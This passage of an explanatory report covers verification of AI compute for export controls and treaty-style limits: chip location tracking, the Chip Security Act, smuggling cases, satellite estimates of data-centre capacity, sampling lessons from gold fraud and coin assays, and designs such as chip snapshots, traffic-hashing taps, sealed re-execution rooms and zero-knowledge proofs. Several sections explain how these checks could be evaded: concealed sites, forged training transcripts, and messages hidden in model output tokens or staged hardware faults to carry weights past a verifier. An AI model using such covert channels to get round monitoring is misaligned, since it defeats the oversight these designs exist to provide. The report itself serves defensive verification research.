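In 2025, Scher and Thiergart rated this kind of tracking as highly feasible but two to four years away. By the end of that year, Nvidia was already building software that estimates a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Nvidia says the software can monitor Hopper chips but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

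On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make its location-verification tool mandatory for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, uses its records in audits. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and that CSET says such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

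Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Customers install Fleet Intelligence themselves, and a smuggler has no reason to. The tool is more likely to help by showing that a chip has stopped reporting from a declared site. It also can't show who is using a chip. For example, if a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, every location check will correctly place them in Malaysia.

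### The Chip Security Act

The American Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating the Act's inclusion in the annual defence bill and expected a final text in December, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

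The requirement has become looser. A version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) called for a mechanism on each chip "that permits location verification". The March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, calls for one that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted the chip, and it accepts periodic site audits. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year after enactment to impose it. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when an audit is due can move incriminating equipment first.

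Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: inspections, company attestations and response-time checks. An attestation would be just another company declaration. It also reports that in March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, but the release of Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

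### How smuggling comes to light

Inspections can fail too. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the defendants set up non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Having a few of the chips sign a random number would have exposed the copies, provided the inspectors made sure the signatures came from the machines in front of them.

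*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely smuggling routes and uncover the ownership structure behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. Tracing chips through paperwork is similar to Pratt's plan to watch purchases of platinum.

Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. Trackers work in transit, when chips cannot respond to a landmark server. But they follow the package or server rather than the chips themselves, so a smuggler who finds and removes them can stop the tracking.

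According to Tavenner, American investigators also rely on intelligence, tips from industry and companies that report themselves. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create a whistleblower programme (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026).

### From cooling equipment to operations

A verifier who cannot enter a site can still estimate how much computing it could hold. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with satellite images, permits and company statements. The cooling equipment of a modern AI data centre usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count the units, measure their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate

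IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers and network equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit states how much water they can handle, which is equivalent to about 212 MW. The overhead for a Google site should be between 1 and 1.2. Dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.1 gives 191 MW for the computers.

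The next step is to estimate computing capacity from power. Epoch AI measures this capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak rate. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the whole site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or 840 per megawatt. If the building has the same mix of chips, it holds the equivalent of 161,000 H100s. The largest training run in the table assumes that they all run for 90 days at 50% of their 16-bit peak, which is a high but plausible utilisation.

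| Step | Estimate for the building | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling capacity | 210.5 MW | Up to a factor of 2, going by product specifications |
| IT power | 191 MW | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |
| Computing capacity | 161,000 H100-equivalents | A further factor of 1.6 if the chips are a generation newer or older |
| Largest 90-day run | 6.2 × 10^26 operations | A factor of 2.2 from the previous two steps combined |

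The first two errors are Epoch AI's figures. The factor of 1.6 is the difference in 16-bit operations per watt between an H100 and a B200, based on Nvidia's published ratings. Training in an 8-bit format could at most double the last figure.

Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of 2 in practice. Where another estimate was available, its cooling model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit these comparisons, so the model may be less accurate at new sites. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

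Chip type may become harder to guess. Epoch AI expects that in the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have 395 MW of IT power and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power would rise 1.7-fold, but computing capacity would rise 4.5-fold. A verifier who measured the new cooling equipment correctly but assumed the old mix of chips would miss almost two-thirds of the capacity.

### Substations, generators and heat

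Other evidence from outside, such as the size of the substation connecting the site to the electricity grid, can narrow the range. A substation's size indicates how much power the site can draw from the grid, but it doesn't firmly limit the site's total power because some sites also generate their own electricity. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for instance, has gas turbines as well as substations.

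Backup generators need air-quality permits, which often state their number and capacity. Operators often install enough backup to cover peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less common at the largest sites. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, including its own models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when a site has started operating. Hot equipment shows that a building is in use but not what the chips are doing. Checking the chips' activity requires measurements inside the site, such as the power and current readings discussed earlier.

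### What a ceiling rules out

To be safe, a verifier has to take the high end of each estimate. For the Omaha building, this raises the ceiling from 6.2 × 10^26 to about 1.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. The building could not have performed a run of 10^28 operations in that time, even in an 8-bit format.

Today's legal thresholds are far below this ceiling. At the central estimate, the building could reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 35 hours and the Californian threshold of 10^26 in about 15 days. To rule out a 90-day run of 10^25, the verifier would have to show that a site could hold fewer than about 2,600 H100s, which would need only about 3 MW. Estimates from outside are therefore better suited to limits on very large runs or on a site's total capacity.

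They can also test a declared number of chips. If an operator declared 50,000 H100s in a building with cooling for 160,000, the errors in the table could not easily explain the gap. The operator might have installed extra cooling for future expansion, but the verifier would have good reason to ask for a visit.

### Sites that are easy to miss

Some large sites have no visible cooling equipment to measure. Epoch AI says Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own Trainium AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

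Computing can also be spread over several buildings. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio uses tents, rented space and Meta's own buildings. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI had to combine land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and images of cooling equipment to estimate Prometheus's capacity.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its database is missing many sites below 100 MW, which could together hold a lot of computing capacity. At Omaha's ratio of chips to power, a 100 MW site could perform 10^26 operations in four weeks. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

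These results are for companies that mostly aren't hiding their data centres. Epoch AI finds many sites through news reports and company announcements, and much of its detailed evidence comes from public American permits. A government that wanted to conceal a data centre could keep the permits secret and put the cooling equipment under a roof or release the heat into a river. It could also divide the chips among ordinary-looking buildings. The verifier would have to find the sites through purchases, electricity records or informants before it could measure anything.

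## Random sampling and control over the test

Even a good test fails if the party being tested controls how it is done. Until 2020, the jeweller Wuhan Kingold borrowed against bars of gilded copper, although weighing just one in water would have exposed the fraud. The loans from 15 institutions reached 25.3 billion yuan ($3.7 billion), according to the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *How a $3.7 Billion Gold Fraud Shook China’s Financial System* (2026).

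### How Kingold's bars passed inspection

Kingold's gold bars were tested, but people at the lenders gave conflicting accounts of who controlled the testing. In Sixth Tone's *The Mystery of $2 Billion of Loans Backed by Fake Gold* (2020), a reprint of Caixin's investigation, sources at Minsheng Trust and Dongguan Trust said that outside institutions tested the bars, and that representatives of Kingold, the lenders and the insurers watched the delivery. But an employee of a third lender, Hengfeng Bank, said that Kingold had controlled both the testing and access to the gold. South China Morning Post's *How Kingold Jewelry's fake gold bars slipped through scrutiny* names the Hubei provincial assay office and a university gem centre among the reported inspectors.

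Small samples cannot explain the failure. One trust company source said that lenders could test only a random selection of bars. But if half the bars in a vault were copper, five random picks would include at least one copper bar 97% of the time. When Hengfeng's new managers tested their collateral, they found only copper, so testing a single bar would have been enough to expose the fraud. Either the original testers did not get a random sample, or somebody falsified the results or swapped the bars afterwards. A swap seems less likely at Minsheng, where records showed that nobody had opened the vault.

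Some of the people responsible for checking the gold may not have wanted to know whether it was fake. Hengfeng Bank lent Kingold 8 billion yuan, and in return Kingold agreed to help the bank write off 500 million yuan of bad loans. A regulatory official told Caixin that earlier fake-gold frauds had often involved collusion between borrowers and financial institutions.

Other lenders relied on the insurance more than on the gold. Kingold's chairman, Jia Zhihong, also cited the insurance when a reporter asked about the bars, saying, "How could it be fake if insurance companies agreed to cover it?" But the main insurer's provincial branch had rejected this kind of business in January 2015, partly because of problems verifying the gold, according to Caixin's digest. A local manager, Jia's brother-in-law, reportedly pushed the policies through anyway.

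The fraud came to light when lenders wanted their money back. Dongguan Trust found copper in its bars in February 2020, and Minsheng found it in May after obtaining a court order to test its own. China's banking regulator then warned that some institutions' internal controls "exist in name only", according to Caixin's *Banking Regulator Warns of Flawed Risk Management in Fake Gold Case* (2020). Jia received a life sentence for fraud and bribery in May 2024. By April 2026, a Wuhan court had declared the insurance policies void but ordered the insurers to pay about 2.2 billion yuan, or 15% of the unrecovered principal, because they had ignored warnings.

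### Taking control away from the maker

Britain tests its new coins every year in the Trial of the Pyx, which dates from 1248. The jurors belong to the Goldsmiths' Company, an old London guild. *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998* (1998) originally required the Royal Mint to set aside one in every 2,000 gold coins at random. The coins arrive in sealed packets of 50. The jurors open the packets and pick one coin from each, according to Grice's *Trial of the Pyx* (2016). They also check that no coins are missing, and assayers compare the metal with standard plates, according to the Royal Mint Museum's *Trial of the Pyx*. In 2026, the London Assay Office spent three months on a submission of 7,838 coins, which passed, according to the Goldsmiths' Company's *Chancellor receives positive Verdict at Mansion House* (2026).

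The Mint still chooses the coins from which the jury draws its random sample. If its staff knew that a batch was poor, they could set aside only the good coins for the trial, and the jury's sample would not reveal the problem. The trial therefore protects better against careless production than against a dishonest mint.

In the bullion market, an outsider watches the sampling. LBMA's *Good Delivery List Rules* (2026) require a check of every accredited refiner every three years. A supervisor watches the refiner take a sample from a normal batch of molten metal just before casting. The refiner divides the sample into eight pieces and assays one. The supervisor seals the other seven, sends two to the LBMA and leaves five as reserves. Two other refiners, known as referees, then assay those two pieces without knowing who made them.

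A gold refiner passes if its result and the referees' results agree to within 0.15 parts per thousand. If they differ by more than 0.25, the refiner has to provide a new sample within a month. A refiner that fails two rounds in a row is suspended immediately.

The LBMA compares the refiner's own figure with independent measurements of the same metal, much as a verifier would compare an operator's declaration with its own results. The tolerance of 0.15 parts per thousand leaves a little room for cheating, about 1.9 g in a 12.5 kg bar. The refiner also has up to a month's notice, so it could prepare an unusually good batch. It chooses the supervisor from the LBMA's list and pays the fee.

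### How many samples are enough

If a fraction *f* of all items is faulty, one random item is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* random items are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table uses figures from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

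| Random samples | Chance of detection if 1% are faulty | Chance of detection if 0.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of items, so checking 300 pieces of work reveals as much about the fault rate among 30 million pieces as among 30,000.

However, the same fault rate represents more computation at a larger operator. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation disguised a run of 10^25 operations as other declared work. The run would make up about 0.8% of the year's total, and 380 samples of equal size would have a 95% chance of finding part of it. If the operator had 10 million chips, the verifier would need about 38,000 samples for the same chance.

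The formula also assumes that every check of a faulty item reveals the fault. If a check succeeds only with probability *d*, the verifier has to replace *f* with *f* × *d*. For example, a 10 mg balance detects at most 14% of one-ounce tungsten coins, so a dealer using it would need about seven times as many samples.

A sample of any size can miss violations if the operator chooses the items or can predict the verifier's choices, because the operator can keep those items clean. The verifier can prevent this by making the operator commit to a complete record first, then choosing items from it at random. Even a complete record of the listed chips won't reveal chips that are missing from the list.

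### Shavit's plan for inspecting chips

Shavit's 2023 proposal applies random sampling to the chips used for training. It has six steps:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip, beginning at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.
2. At random moments, the chip's built-in software, or firmware, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights (its parameters) held in memory. The developer stores the copy. The firmware records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
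3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the settings, the data in order, and the weights at regular intervals.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
6. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors re-run parts of the transcript. They start from one saved set of weights, train on the recorded data, and check that the result is close to the next saved set.

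If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can use it to check the amount of computation and even the training data, which no power meter could measure. The snapshots have to come at random times because an operator who knew the schedule could load false weights before each one.

The number of inspections follows from the sampling formula. A chip is useful as evidence only if it took part in the run and recorded a snapshot, so

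f = share of chips in the run × (1 − e^(−snapshots per day × days))

With one snapshot every ten days on average and a 30-day inspection period, the second factor is 95%. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, with the same probability would take 24,300 inspections a year. If the operator had 10 million H100s, catching even the larger run would take 77,200.

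Shavit estimates that around 230 inspectors could look for training runs of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the stated size, because snapshots taken before a run reaches the limit don't prove a violation. However, Shavit assumes that chips run at their peak rate. At realistic utilisation, a run would need more chips or more time and would be easier to find.

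The transcript is the weakest part of the plan. Researchers have forged records that passed earlier versions of the partial re-run, and an operator might spend more on a forgery than on the original training. Shavit suggests making developers generate their starting weights from a short random seed, so they cannot present one long run as several short ones. Developers could also commit to their data before training. Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem.

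The firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt from the snapshots.

### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Newer designs do not need special firmware. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer keeps the data. The verifier can later ask for the data behind any hash and detect any change, because altered data would not match the hash.

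Rival countries would struggle to agree on a chip that both could trust, so the design does not need one. A passive glass splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave. To stop the developer from hiding messages in the traffic, the device releases data packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites unused or arbitrary parts of their headers. When this requires random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

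These measures would not prevent undeclared work inside the data centre, but they would make it harder to get the results out. The largest remaining leak is through the AI's answers. If the verifier cannot reproduce the answers exactly, a developer can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens a second, this is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Messages hidden in fake hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

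Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration device, and the parts to cost less than the labour. They have tested the design only in a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits a second, compared with the 100 gigabits a second that a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries. Other researchers, however, have built devices that clean up packet headers at that higher speed.

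Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. According to Cankaya, the taps for inference could surround a group of a few hundred accelerators, because mostly text and files would cross the boundary. For training, the taps might have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much heavier traffic between its chips.

### Re-running samples in a sealed room

Cankaya's working draft combines the taps with a guarded room inside the developer's data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters from different suppliers, including one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters' only outside connections are a few controlled links.

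The verifier sends randomly chosen hashes into the room over a one-way link. The developer supplies the matching data and the details needed to repeat the computation. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the computation and compares its output with the recorded output. If the clusters agree, a very short result leaves the room.

Ordinary GPUs can do the heavy arithmetic even if nobody fully trusts them. A simpler, trusted device gives them the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed output, so a compromised GPU cannot just return the expected answer.

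If the developer cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. A different output is harder to interpret, because the developer may have lied about the work or supplied wrong details, or the equipment may have made an error. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate. If they treated every technical fault as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused every fault, a developer could get away with cheating.

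Secrecy is a serious problem because the verifier's computers would process the developer's model weights and customer data. Cankaya allows practically no leakage to the verifier. Even a deliberate fault can signal one bit by preventing a result from leaving the room, so the parties would have to limit the number of faults.

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets rather than estimates. The draft also calls for deployment within weeks or months, using existing kinds of parts, but it leaves basic questions open, such as how to install the taps securely and how to power the room without creating a leak. Guards would also have to prevent signals from bypassing the taps through radio waves or power lines.

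### Why honest results can differ

Re-running the same calculation does not always give the same answer, because rounding depends on the order of additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. The order of additions on a GPU can vary with the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together. In training, these small differences can grow from step to step.

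The verifier could accept results that are close enough, as the LBMA does with assays. That would avoid many false accusations but leave room for forged records or hidden messages.

Alternatively, the developer could record everything that affects the rounding. Cankaya lists the chip model, exact weights, software versions, division of work among chips, and batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. During inference, only the batch size changes from one pass to the next, so keeping the record should add little overhead. The verifier could then reproduce the result exactly on the same type of chip or in software that imitates it. Cankaya has demonstrated the software method on a model with 4 billion parameters, but has not yet optimised it for speed.

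Exact repetition adds more overhead in training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, report an overhead of 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. A common way of splitting each layer of a larger model across several chips is still a problem, because the available repeatable settings slow communication between chips by 64–89%.

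### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that its secret model produced a recorded output, and the verifier's computers would never handle the model. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with such proofs if they needed little enough computation.

Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation currently need far more computation than the work they verify. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself requires about 5 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 can perform in well under a second.

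Random sampling could make the proofs practical for inference. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs from a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules.

Proving a whole training run takes much more computation. Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times the original computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only random samples of the recorded steps, and estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, excluding the cost of generating the proofs. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. Their design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training at several sites, so it could not verify a model like DeepSeek-V3. The design still uses network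 taps, because without them the developer could prove statements about invented records.

### Who controls each part

| Procedure | Who holds the object? | Who chooses the sample? | Who or what measures it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingold's gold | Lenders, after delivery | Unclear | Outside testers, with Kingold in control by one account |
| Trial of the Pyx | Royal Mint, until the trial | Mint, then the jury | London Assay Office |
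| LBMA check | Refiner | Refiner, with a supervisor watching | Two referees who don't know the refiner |
| Shavit's plan | Developer | Inspectors | Chip firmware, then computers that both sides trust |
| Taps and sealed room | Developer | Verifier | Verifier's taps, then computers from all sides |

In the LBMA's check, two pieces of the metal leave the refinery under seal, but in both AI designs the developer normally keeps the chips and the original data. The verifier therefore also needs physical security. Shavit assumes a determined developer could defeat a chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Cankaya uses guards, cameras and inspections to protect the taps and the sealed room.

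### What re-execution adds to a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues' bound on hidden compute, β, assumes that all the declared work ran. If some of it did not, the operator could have used the electricity set aside for that work for something else, and the bound would be too low.

Re-running random samples tests this assumption. If 3,000 samples all match their recorded outputs, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the declared work is false, provided every check would have detected a false entry. A model that uses less compute might sometimes produce the same text as the declared one, so Cankaya suggests also recording hashes of intermediate results. The verifier would also have to look for repeated requests, because an operator could compute an answer once and declare the work many times.

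The re-runs can also lower β by showing how much energy the declared work needs, if the verifier knows the clock speed. However, they cover only the work that the operator declares. A model trained in secret and kept inside the data centre might leave no trace in the outgoing traffic, but training it would still use electricity that a meter could measure.
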